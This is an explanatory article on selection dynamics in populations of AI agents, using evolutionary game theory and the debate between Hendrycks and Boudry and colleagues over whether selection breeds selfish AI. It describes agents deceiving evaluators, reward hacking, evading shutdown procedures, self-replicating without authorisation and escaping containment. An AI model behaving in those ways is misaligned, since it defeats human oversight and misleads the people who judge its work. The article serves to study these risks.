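# Selection for exploitation in long-running populations of AI agents

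## What selection, persistence and exploitation mean in an agent population

An AI agent is a program, today usually running on a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, writing files, sending messages and sometimes spending money. Companies and researchers now run agents in groups, some of which last a long time. The make-up of a long-running group can change even if no one redesigns the agents, because operators keep and copy the agents that do well and drop those that do badly. Biologists call this selection, and they have long known that it can spread a trait that puts its bearer ahead of its neighbours but leaves everybody worse off. The question for AI agents is whether their populations shift toward strategies that profit at others' expense, and which arrangements keep cooperative strategies in place.

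### The conditions for selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out along with objections to them. A population of agents meets these conditions when agents differ in some trait (variation), copies resemble their parents in that trait more than they resemble the rest of the population (heredity), and agents with some variants of the trait leave more copies than agents with others (differential copying).

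Lewontin's original wording required fitness itself to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007) explains why this is too strong in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. If tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects reproduction by the time that generation grows up. Lewontin's later versions require only that the trait be heritable.

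In Godfrey-Smith's view, variation need not be random, and it makes no theoretical difference whether selection is natural or done by a human breeder. An engineer who copies the best-scoring agent every week therefore meets the conditions as fully as a market that bankrupts the worst. How quickly agents reproduce matters as well as how many copies they make. If every agent splits into two, but one type splits daily and another every second day, then after two days a fast agent has four descendants and a slow one has two. Deletion alone is a more doubtful case. Switching off the weakest half of a population changes its make-up once, but no further change follows until someone refills the places by copying, and Godfrey-Smith is inclined to treat such culling as only part of the process.

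Variation among AI agents may not be random, because a language model may rewrite a prompt for a purpose, or an agent may design its own successor. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) therefore replaces random mutation with a branching tree of programs, in which each program determines which descendants it proposes and humans decide how much computing power each lineage receives. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, in a 2026 warning about "evolvable AI" publicised by the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, also expect such systems to inherit acquired traits and to improve by design. Selection can still operate on variants produced this way, but Godfrey-Smith notes that it then explains less of the outcome, because the variants already partly fit their environment before selection acts.

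What a parent agent passes to its copies depends on the system. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists prompts, memories, adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model), tools, code and policies. A copy could also inherit a model's full weights, the numbers set by training. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-improving coding system, agents modify their own code, and later generations keep the changes that worked. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), copies inherit only the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of an agent's input.

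If every agent in a population runs on the same model, the weights do not vary, so selection among those agents cannot change them, however long the run. When an agent writes a trick into a file that the whole group reads, every agent that reads the file can acquire the trick, even if it does not descend from the writer. The trick then spreads at its own rate, which a count of surviving agents does not measure.

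The three conditions do not always occur together, either. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes language models that copy themselves with heritable variation. The simplest model already copied itself so well that there was no room for a visible improvement through selection, so the researchers built a deliberately poor copier to study selection.

### Selection, learning and starting disposition

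Agents in a simulated village might steal more in the tenth epoch than in the first for several reasons. An epoch is one period of play, after which someone counts the scores and may copy, change or remove agents. If the thieves left more copies and no individual agent changed its behaviour, the cause is selection. If the same agents discovered during play that theft benefits them, the cause is learning within an agent's life. The underlying model may also have been disposed to steal from the start, and food happened to be scarce in the tenth epoch. The records of thefts per epoch could look identical in all of these cases, but changing the copying rule would fix only an increase caused by selection.

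Published experiments differ in which of these they can show. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) reports cooperation, aggression and hoarding in a society of language-model agents without behavioural instructions, examples or fine-tuning. It attributes these behaviours to the model's pretrained policy, so they are evidence about a starting disposition. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying and colleagues (2026) let agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents developed deceptive strategies, but Pilgrim and colleagues point out that each agent was changing itself, without selection across the population, so "evolving" in the title does not refer to selection.

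Learning and selection can also combine. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare populations that start out alike and must adjust to a changed environment. In their Darwinian case, inherited behaviour is fixed, and adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare at the start, because selection must first multiply the few individuals who have it. In the Lamarckian case, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned, so adaptation no longer depends on how common the best behaviour was at the start. In the third case, agent-directed evolution, individuals also generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. This is the fastest route when learning is effective enough, but if the evaluation has the wrong target, more search only brings the population to the wrong behaviour sooner. An agent that keeps a memory file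 and passes it to its copies belongs to the Lamarckian case. For such agents, only the design of the experiment can separate the effects of learning from those of selection. An experimenter can withhold feedback and memory so that no agent learns, or let agents learn but copy none of them, and in either case should record how the agents behave in the first epoch.

Even when no agent learns, a change over epochs does not establish selection. Copying can introduce its own biases. A language model that rewrites prompts may make them slightly longer or more polite each time, so that after twenty rounds the population is wordy and courteous though no one rewarded either quality. In small populations, a few lineages can also crowd out the rest by chance. To account for both effects, researchers run a neutral control that keeps the copying and variation but chooses at random which agents are copied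 and which are removed, regardless of success. Only change beyond that seen in the neutral runs counts as evidence of selection. In the neutral runs of the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, average accuracy rose from 38% to 67% though nothing rewarded it, and across ten runs this rise could not be distinguished from chance. Vallinder and Hughes, who in 2024 followed ten generations of language-model agents through a donor game, had no neutral control and acknowledged that they could not rule out such a bias.

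### Exploitation and hard competition

Exploitation means gaining by making others worse off. (In learning theory, the word means sticking with a known good option instead of exploring.) An agent steals if it moves another agent's credits into its own account, and free-rides if it draws on a common pool of checked answers without checking any itself. It extorts if it cooperates only on terms that always leave it the larger share of the gains, and deceives if it wins a contract by overstating what it can do. It overharvests if it takes from a shared stock, such as a fishery or a common computing budget, faster than the stock renews itself.

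Exploitation can't be defined by harm to others alone, because honest competition has losers too. When one agent solves tasks more cheaply than another and takes its customers, the loser may go bankrupt. A workable test is whether the behaviour would still benefit the agent if nobody else were there to be harmed. The cheaper problem-solver passes because it would still earn its fees without rivals. Theft and free-riding fail because they require a victim or other contributors. Overharvesting also fails, since the sole owner of a fishery would bear all of the depletion and would do better to hold back. The test can be hard to apply to low prices. Selling below cost to ruin a competitor counts as exploitation, because the losses make no sense without a competitor to ruin. Selling cheaply because one's costs are low does not, but an outside observer may find it hard to tell which is happening.

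This definition includes unintended exploitation. In a market that pays per answer, an agent whose instructions make it answer instantly and wrongly profits at its customers' expense, even if nobody planned it. An exploiter may also cooperate some of the time. *The conditional defector strategies can violate the most crucial supporting mechanisms* describes cheaters that occasionally cooperate in order to survive, at some loss to themselves. Counting hostile acts may therefore understate exploitation, which depends on where the gain comes from over the whole course of play.

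### What persistence carries over

A persistent agent is one whose memory, resources or reputation carry over from one epoch to the next. Memory lets the agent respond to how others treated it earlier, which makes repeated play different from a single encounter. Resources help it survive shortages and can be invested. An agent that stole a stockpile early can outlast honest neighbours in a later famine, even after all stealing has stopped. Reputation, unlike memory and resources, is held by other agents, including some that have never dealt with the agent. The agent may be able to shed it by taking a new name.

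The environment also carries the effects of past behavior forward. If one generation overfishes a pond, the next starts with fewer fish, and the shortage affects restrained and greedy agents alike. Descendants are the remaining channel. A strategy can persist through them after the original agent is gone, so the persistence of a strategy is different from the persistence of an agent. Agents with no memory can undergo selection if something copies their instructions. An agent that runs for years and remembers everything may learn a great deal, but this involves no selection if nobody ever copies or replaces it.

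### One step of the donation game

The donation game is about the simplest model of a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. A cooperator incurs a cost *c* to give its partner a benefit *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*, and a defector gives nothing. Suppose *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, and both agents decide once. Two cooperators gain 2 each, and two defectors gain nothing. If a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 3. The defector exploits its partner in this case, whereas two defectors exploit nobody. Defecting saves an agent the cost of 1 whatever its partner does, so defection is the better choice for each agent in a single encounter between strangers, and both defect.

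Replicator dynamics turn these payoffs into a forecast for a population. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, give the standard equation,

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*),

where *x*ᵢ is the share of strategy *i*, *f*ᵢ its fitness and *f̄* the average fitness of the population. A strategy grows if it does better than average and shrinks if it does worse. When agents play in separate epochs, the corresponding rule is that a strategy's new share equals its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness.

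Suppose that 90% of a very large population cooperates, that partners meet at random, and that every agent has a baseline fitness of 1, independent of the game. A cooperator receives 3 from nine partners in ten, or 2.7 on average, and loses 1 by cooperating, so its fitness is 1 + 2.7 − 1 = 2.7. A defector receives the same 2.7 and loses nothing, so its fitness is 3.7. The average fitness is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 3.7 = 2.8. The cooperators' new share is 0.9 × 2.7 / 2.8, or about 87%. Repeating the calculation gives the following sequence.

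| Epoch | Cooperators' share | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.80 |
| 1 | 87% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 70% | 2.40 |
| 7 | 39% | 1.77 |
| 11 | 0.4% | 1.01 |

How fast the cooperators decline depends on how much the game's payoffs affect which agents are copied. Nowak and colleagues write fitness as 1 + *wF*, where *F* is the payoff and *w* the intensity of selection. The table uses *w* = 1. If operators copied agents mainly for other reasons, *w* might be 0.1, and the cooperators would still decline, but only from 90% to 89.2% in the first step.

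Average fitness falls even though the fitter type spreads, because the spread of defectors also worsens the social environment. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, separates these two effects. If every agent kept its old score, the shift toward defectors would raise the average, here from 2.80 to 2.83, which is the direct effect of selection. But each agent now meets fewer cooperators and receives about 0.10 less, whichever strategy it follows, so the average ends at 2.74. The geneticist Sewall Wright had already recognised that selection can lower average fitness when fitness depends on who else is in the population, as *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* recounts. *The impact of random frequency-dependent mutations on the average population fitness* cites the example of φ6, a virus that infects bacteria, in which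 a defecting variant does better than the residents while it is rare but leaves average fitness lower once it has taken over.

### The Price equation

Replicator dynamics assume perfect copies. A more general piece of bookkeeping, due to George Price, drops that assumption. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, it reads

ΔE(*z*) = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*),

where *z* is any measurable trait, *w* is an agent's fitness relative to the average, and Δ*z* is the difference between an agent and its offspring. In words, the change in the average trait equals a selection term, the covariance between the trait and fitness, plus a transmission term, the average difference between parents and offspring, with each parent weighted by its fitness. A covariance registers association of any kind. A trait can thus increase merely because it accompanies another trait that earns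 copies, and biologists call such pairs correlated traits.

In the donation game, *z* is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. The selection term in the first step is −0.032 and the transmission term is zero, which matches the fall in cooperators from 90% to about 87%. Now suppose that a language model writes the copies' prompts and is biased toward cooperation, so that 24% of the defectors' copies become cooperators. The transmission term becomes +0.032 and cancels the selection term, so the share of cooperators stays at 90%. Someone who tracked only that share would miss the selection against cooperation, which is as strong as before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Samir Okasha holds that a population in this balance undergoes natural selection even though it does not evolve.

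In a neutral control, success has no bearing on copying, so the selection term is zero apart from chance and only transmission remains. In the example, cooperation would then rise by 2.4 percentage points in the first epoch. Under selection, the same bias contributes a larger 3.2 points, because defectors leave more copies for the model to rewrite. A neutral run therefore shows the direction and rough size of a copying bias, but one cannot simply subtract its result from that of the selected run.

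The equation is an identity, true of any two generations once someone has measured them, so it predicts nothing by itself. Critics have compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. To make a forecast, one must also specify who gets copied and how.

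### Chance and imitation in small populations

Agent experiments often involve a few dozen agents, too few to follow the smooth curve of the replicator equation. The usual model for such cases is the Moran process. At each step, one agent chosen at random disappears and a copy of another replaces it, so the population size stays constant. An agent's chance of being copied is proportional to its fitness. In a population of 20 with 18 cooperators and the payoffs above, a single step adds a defector about 12% of the time and removes one about 9% of the time; otherwise the mix stays the same. Defectors have a clear advantage, but they can easily die out by chance while there are still few of them. Even if two types are equally fit, one eventually takes over by chance alone, and a single agent of a new type with no advantage has a 1 in 20 chance of its type taking over.

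Nowak and colleagues note that the same steps can describe learning from others, where an agent, instead of dying, picks a teacher and adopts the teacher's strategy, with fitter agents more likely to be picked. In payoff-biased imitation, an agent compares itself directly with a randomly chosen peer and copies the peer's setup with a probability that rises with how much better the peer is doing. *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* sets this probability at 1/(1 + e^(β(π₁ − π₂))), where π₁ is the agent's own payoff, π₂ the peer's, and β the intensity of selection. At β = 0, the agent copies the peer half the time, whatever their payoffs. At β = 1, a cooperator who observes a defector earning one unit more switches 73% of the time, and a defector who observes that cooperator switches 27% of the time. Under weak selection, the rule gives each strategy the same chance of taking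 over as the Moran process does. Selection therefore doesn't require any agent to die or go bankrupt. If every operator keeps the same agents but borrows prompts from whoever is earning most, the prompts are under selection.

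## The dispute over whether selection makes AI populations selfish

Operators who copy whichever agents earn most put those agents under selection, but this alone does not determine which traits will spread. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, expects selection to favor AIs that advance their own interests in ways that harm humans. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels fear a similar outcome once AIs reproduce outside human control. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that dogs are also under selection, and that people have made them docile by deciding which ones reproduce. The two sides disagree about which traits selection will favor, but both accept Lewontin's conditions as the test for selection, and neither denies that AI development can meet them.

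### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, even if many developers don't want this. He does not consider an altruistic AI a counterexample, because other developers will build less altruistic ones that outcompete it.

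Hendrycks supports the premise about AI development by going through Lewontin's conditions. AIs vary because companies and armies want them for different jobs and give them different goals and constraints. New AIs resemble old ones because developers modify earlier versions or imitate successful ones, and even a model trained from scratch reuses architectures and data that worked before. Some designs also spread more widely than others. Competition could make selection dominant. Managers check an AI's decisions at first, but after months without an error the checks look like a waste of money, and a firm that keeps them loses ground to firms that drop them. AI development then depends less on human intentions and more on which designs happen to spread.

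Hendrycks sees the same pressure in the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and language models gained abilities their developers had not foreseen. At each step, developers accepted less transparency for better performance. This history supports the claim that competition can erode a safety property, but the premise about selfishness needs separate support because a system can be opaque without being selfish.

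Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish agents rests partly on the options open to them. Suppose that one company instructs its agent never to break the law, and a rival instructs its agent not to get caught. The agents usually behave alike, but when an undetected offence would pay, only the rival's agent can commit it. That agent therefore earns more on average, and more firms copy it. Even a small advantage can spread quickly if copying is frequent. If an offence doubles the fee on one job in a hundred, and agents are copied in proportion to their earnings, the less scrupulous agents grow from 1% of a large population to half of it in about 460 rounds of copying. This takes almost nine years if copying is weekly, but less than three weeks if it is hourly. Hendrycks thinks that several AI generations could fit into a few minutes.

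Other traits could spread in similar ways. An AI that is useful to its owner gains users, but so does one that only appears useful, for instance by telling people what they already believe. An AI that is hard to switch off because daily operations depend on it will outlast one that is easy to switch off. None of this requires malice, as Hendrycks illustrates with the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow may eat it. The fluke has no plan, but its ancestors left more offspring when they made ants climb.

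Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that increases the spread of an AI's own information, often at others' expense. Hendrycks (2024), in lecture slides also titled *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, specifies that selfish AIs would be both egoistic and nepotistic, meaning they would favour their own kind as well as themselves. The term covers more than exploitation. Hendrycks often counts an AI as selfish when it takes over a worker's job, though the AI would earn just as much if there had been no worker to displace. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues, extends the word to AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors, because this reduces human control. Because the definition is so wide, some of the evidence that selection favours "selfish" AIs may show only that it favours useful ones.

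Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms that lead animals to cooperate would give AIs little reason to cooperate with people. Direct reciprocity, cooperating with a partner according to how that partner has treated you, is useful only while the partner has something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, and AIs far more capable than people would have as little reason to cooperate with us. A good reputation among people would lose its value to such AIs for the same reason. Sacrifices for relatives can spread when relatedness exceeds the ratio of the helper's cost to the relative's benefit, but AIs resemble one another more than they resemble people, so kin selection would make them favour other AIs. Competition between groups favours groups whose members help each other, but a group of AIs gains nothing by including people who contribute nothing. Hendrycks also does not rely on intelligence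 to make AIs moral, because that would require that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for people, and that AIs act on them.

This argument is about how AIs will treat people, and Hendrycks is less definite about how they will treat each other. He thinks it is reasonable to expect reciprocity within a community of AIs, but he also cites the biologist John Maynard Smith on how agents evolve to exploit generosity, and warns of a world full of AIs in perpetual conflict. Agents that never stole from one another but jointly overcharged their human customers would therefore not refute him.

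### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made a more conditional case in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. Their abstract, which The Living Library reprinted under the title *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, defines evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from the open environment.

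Boudry's essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which quotes Müller and colleagues' paper at length, gives examples of both breeding and ecosystems. Engineers act as breeders when they generate variants of a prompt or a model, score them and build on the best. Tierra, a digital world in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, was a sealed ecosystem in which parasites evolved. Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving closer to the ecosystem case, above all the Darwin Gödel Machine, because its agents improve their own ability to write the next version. Boudry points out that two coding tests chosen by people still largely decide which of those agents become parents.

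A market in which unprofitable agents go bankrupt has features of both breeding and ecology. People write its rules, but nobody picks the survivors, and an agent's earnings depend on what customers and rival agents do. Whichever term one uses, the outcome depends on which behaviour earns money under the rules.

Müller and colleagues grant that human control of copying lowers the risk, as Rob Brooks notes in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, but they doubt that this control would last. Farmers have bred animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which don't affect whether a farmer can control a herd. Developers, however, will breed AI for cognitive capacity, and the researchers expect this to make AIs both more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. In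 terms of the Price equation, they expect capacity and controllability to be negatively correlated, so a developer who selects only for high test scores would unintentionally reduce controllability.

They also warn that imperfect control selects for the ability to evade it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one self-copying program in a million can evade a shutdown procedure. In each epoch, the procedure removes 98% of the programs that can't evade it, and the survivors copy themselves to fill the space. Evaders make up 11% of the population after three epochs and 86% after four. If the procedure removes only half of the other programs, evaders need about 20 epochs to reach half of the population. Stricter control therefore selects faster for evasion once evaders exist. But it may also prevent them from ever arising if it starts early, because a population of only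 a few thousand copies probably contains no evaders.

In their view, none of this requires AIs to match human intelligence. The rabies virus manipulates mammals, which are far more complex. Since AIs and people use some of the same resources, a program that copied itself efficiently enough would eventually divert resources that people need.

### Selection when AIs design their successors

Harm can also spread while humans keep control of copying, and Harris shows how with his branching tree of programs, which grows from a single root program and never contains the same program twice. The number *Q*ₙₘ is the probability that program *m* proposes program *n*. It depends only on how *m* runs, so nobody controls it directly. The fitness *f*ₘ is the computing power that humans allot to *m*'s descendants. If *y*ₘ(*t*) is the amount of program *m* in generation *t*, then

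*y*ₙ(*t* + 1) = Σₘ *Q*ₙₘ *f*ₘ *y*ₘ(*t*).

A program's own fitness is a poor guide to its future in this model, because its descendants may be much better or worse than it is. Harris therefore defines a lineage exponent,

*g*ₙ = lim *Z*ₙ(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* → ∞,

where *Z*ₙ(*s*) is the total amount of *n*'s descendants after *s* generations, starting from one unit of *n*. The exponent is the long-run growth factor per generation. It equals the geometric mean, over generations, of the average fitness in the lineage.

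Suppose program A has fitness 4 but all its descendants have fitness 1.5, whereas program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 2. After one generation, A's lineage is four times as large as B's. After six, A's lineage has 30.4 units and B's has 32, and A's keeps falling further behind because its exponent is 1.5 and B's is 2. A program's descendants cannot have a higher exponent than it does, because its exponent already reflects the best they can do. When every program has a well-defined exponent, any branch whose exponent drops below the root's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

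Fitness may not rise over time. If each program proposes only a slightly worse successor, fitness falls forever, because humans have nothing better to choose. Harris can rule this out by assuming that every program has a fixed minimum probability, η, of producing a "locked copy", which has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself. A developer does something similar by keeping a frozen version of each agent in use alongside its modified successors.

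If every program meets this condition and fitness has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest value that the tree can reach or approach. For any level slightly below that value, some program has higher fitness, and its locked copies multiply faster than that level forever. Locked copies below the level multiply more slowly. Unlocked programs above it lose at least a share η of their descendants to locked lines in every generation, which slows the growth of the unlocked population. The locked, high-fitness lines therefore take over. A weaker condition, in which each program has at least probability η of producing an equally fit or fitter descendant, guarantees a minimum rate of long-run growth but allows average fitness to oscillate forever.

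Harris then splits fitness into a part earned by real usefulness and a part earned by deceiving the evaluator:

*f* = *f*ᵤ + *f*_d.

He assumes that each part of fitness has a maximum and that programs can approach both maxima together. Total fitness converges to the sum of the maxima, and neither part can exceed its own maximum, so both parts converge to their maxima. The population becomes as useful as possible and deceptive to whatever degree most increases fitness. In the model, this happens even if no program has a motive to deceive, as long as humans give more computing power to programs that mislead them.

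Harris's result depends heavily on the assumption that programs can approach both maxima together. Suppose instead that each agent has ten hours of computing time to divide between doing a job and making the result look good. If an hour of work adds 1 to its score and an hour of polishing adds 2, the fittest agent spends all ten hours polishing, and if those values are swapped, it spends all ten working. A trade-off can make the outcome better or much worse than in Harris's result, depending on how easily an agent can fool the evaluator.

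Harris provisionally proposes taking human judgement out of reproduction and allotting computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. Nothing would then select for the ability to deceive a human evaluator. He grants that reward hacking would remain, with AIs finding ways to score well without doing what the test's designers wanted. By the same proof, if *f*_d stands for points gained through flaws in the test, selection maximises those points just as it maximised deception. Hendrycks describes an agent that earned points for hitting targets in a boat-racing game. It went round in a circle hitting the same three targets, crashed into other boats, caught fire, and outscored agents that followed the course.

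Objective criteria do not protect third parties either. Profit is as objective as any benchmark, and an agent can raise its profit by theft. A criterion discourages theft only if harming others lowers the agent's score, which requires someone to measure the harm. Objective criteria therefore suit tasks such as writing a program that must pass a thorough test better than they suit business advice, where the customer's judgement is often the only available measure of quality.

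Rare disasters can also still happen in a population that converges to high fitness. If the average usefulness of programs varies smoothly with fitness and stays within finite limits, the population's expected usefulness converges to its value at the highest fitness. This guarantee fails if a single bad program could do unlimited damage, because selection makes bad programs rare but doesn't eliminate them.

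The model cannot represent exploitation among agents, because each program's fitness is fixed regardless of which other programs are running. In the donation game, by contrast, a defector's fitness depends on how many cooperators it can meet. Harris lists the absence of communication, coalitions and strategic interaction among the model's limitations. The model shows how a trait that fools an evaluator can spread under human control, but other models are needed to test whether agents come to exploit one another.

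### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" midway through his argument. He argues that AIs undergo it because they meet Lewontin's minimal conditions, which dog breeding meets as fully as evolution in the wild. But his evidence that it produces selfishness comes from lions, cuckoos and liver flukes, which evolved without anyone guiding the process. Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't matter for Lewontin's conditions, but argue that it is decisive for which traits to expect.

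Boudry and Friederich borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, in which populations can be nearer to or further from the textbook case of natural selection along several dimensions. In the textbook case, variation is mostly small and undirected, and offspring inherit only from their parents. AI developers make large, deliberate changes and take ideas from rival firms, so lines of descent mix. Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to whether anyone with foresight does the selecting.

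Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that today's AIs are domesticated because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. Breeders have made many dog breeds meek by keeping aggressive dogs from reproducing. But selection can also make domesticated animals or AIs dangerous if breeders want that. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed lethal AIs.

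Competition among breeders might still produce AIs that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich respond with the history of aviation and nuclear power. Flying has become much safer even though airlines compete, because passengers want safety, regulators demand it, and an airline can fail after a disaster. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, contrary to predictions that competition would erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate. It has far more uses, so regulators cannot concentrate on a few known failures such as loss of coolant, and its developers understand its inner workings less well.

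These cases show that competition can coexist with rising safety, but they apply only partly to exploitation. Airline passengers choose the airline and are also at risk in a crash, so their demand favours safe airlines. When an agent free-rides on other people's agents, its owner gains and other people bear the loss. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that man selects only for his own good, and an owner who does so has no reason to drop a profitable free-rider. Pollution is a closer comparison, and Hendrycks uses it. Domestication alone would not protect the victims, but liability law could change the owner's incentives by making him pay for the damage.

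The domestication argument depends on human supervision. If AIs "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to become selfish, as Hendrycks fears. They add that even then selection would not be blind if very intelligent AIs planned their own evolution, which they think might happen. Such planning would help others only if the AIs took others' interests into account.

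### Can breeders keep control?

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, which PNAS published in July 2026. The journal also published a response, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026). Much of the exchange concerns whether breeders could lose control of AIs whose reproduction they still manage.

Boudry cites chess computers against the claim that breeding for cognitive capacity erodes control. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now far outplay grandmasters without having become any harder to control. In his view, a desire for self-preservation or dominance doesn't come with intelligence and must be programmed or produced by thousands of generations of blind selection. The example is good evidence that skill in a task does not bring ambition with it. It is weaker evidence about agents that write code, send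 messages and spend money, because a chess program can only choose moves, and better moves give it no influence over its operators. Greater capacity could also erode control without any desire for dominance, by making an agent's mistakes and shortcuts harder to detect.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues worry mainly about detection. They argue that people will have to judge complex AIs by outward behaviour, as breeders judge animals, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the risk worse. Arithmetic supports their point about testing. If an agent fails disastrously in one run out of 10,000, a developer who tests it 1,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing no failure, but a million runs after release would produce about 100 failures.

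In *What Does AI Want?*, his response to the reply, Boudry concedes that AI may remain opaque and that this carries risk. He observes that breeders had the same problem for millennia, choosing among dogs without knowing any genetics. Boudry and Friederich mention one unpleasant surprise, that breeding often turned potato varieties poisonous by reactivating a dormant gene. A farmer could discard the poisonous potatoes, but an agent's copies may be running in thousands of companies before the first disaster.

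The number of breeders is also in dispute. Müller and colleagues objected in April that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control. Anyone can copy and modify an AI whose weights are public. Even if its developer selected for docility, a platform may later select for engagement and a criminal for the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers and dog owners with different tastes produced past crops and breeds, and that this variety makes it less likely that all AIs will converge on one selfish type. His reply is plausible where breeders want different things, but less so where they all want profit, because other owners are likely to adopt a trick that raises one owner's profit.

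Boudry accepts that people may breed AIs for harmful purposes, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. He attributes such harm to human intentions and thinks that calling the AI "selfish" adds nothing. Similarly, the preferences of poodle owners are enough to explain why poodles are fluffy, without saying that poodles' genes manipulate people. This is a reasonable objection to the word "selfish", but it doesn't make the AI any less harmful, and a population can fill with exploitative agents whether or not their owners intended it.

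The parties disagree most sharply about deception, partly because they mean different things by it. Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI that notices what its breeders select for and hides its selfish aims must already have those aims, so this scenario cannot explain how selection would create them. For selection to be the cause, deceptiveness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry adds that deception, in the biological sense, helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, whereas deceiving people has no effect on a deployed language model's future propagation. He thinks that what looks like deception in such models mostly reflects their training on human writing. If so, the agents would start with this disposition rather than acquire it through selection among them.

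The claim about propagation may hold for a model that answers questions and doesn't affect decisions about its successor, but it does not hold for a population in which operators copy the agents with the best customer ratings or the highest income. If agents in such a population can raise their ratings by overstating their results, their propagation depends on successful deception, and in Harris's model the trait can spread without any prior selfish aim. Boudry's strongest answer is that AI companies retrain models that deceive people, so in practice deception lowers fitness. He cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has pushed companies towards better alignment, with newer models scoring better on alignment tests. The scores are some evidence that breeders are getting what they want, but they are not conclusive on their own, because a model that had only learned to recognise the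 tests would also score well.

### Escape and precaution

Boudry thinks the two sides largely agree that blind selection is dangerous. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette in May 2026, he wrote that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction, and that Müller and colleagues appear to accept this. The two sides disagree about how close AI systems are to escaping. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite one study in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly prompted to, and another in which models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. They say that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities make a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible.

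A reader of Boudry's essay raised another case, in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that agents can escape containment, but it does not show selection, which would also require Lewontin's conditions to hold among copies of the escaped agents.

Boudry thinks that self-replicating AIs will probably get loose at some point, by accident or through malice, and be hard to eliminate completely. He doubts that this would be a catastrophe, because computer viruses and antivirus programs have adapted to each other for decades without either winning permanently, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He expects people to use docile AIs to hunt the feral ones. But his comparison implies that some harm would continue, since criminals still use malware to rob people and everyone pays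 for protection against it.

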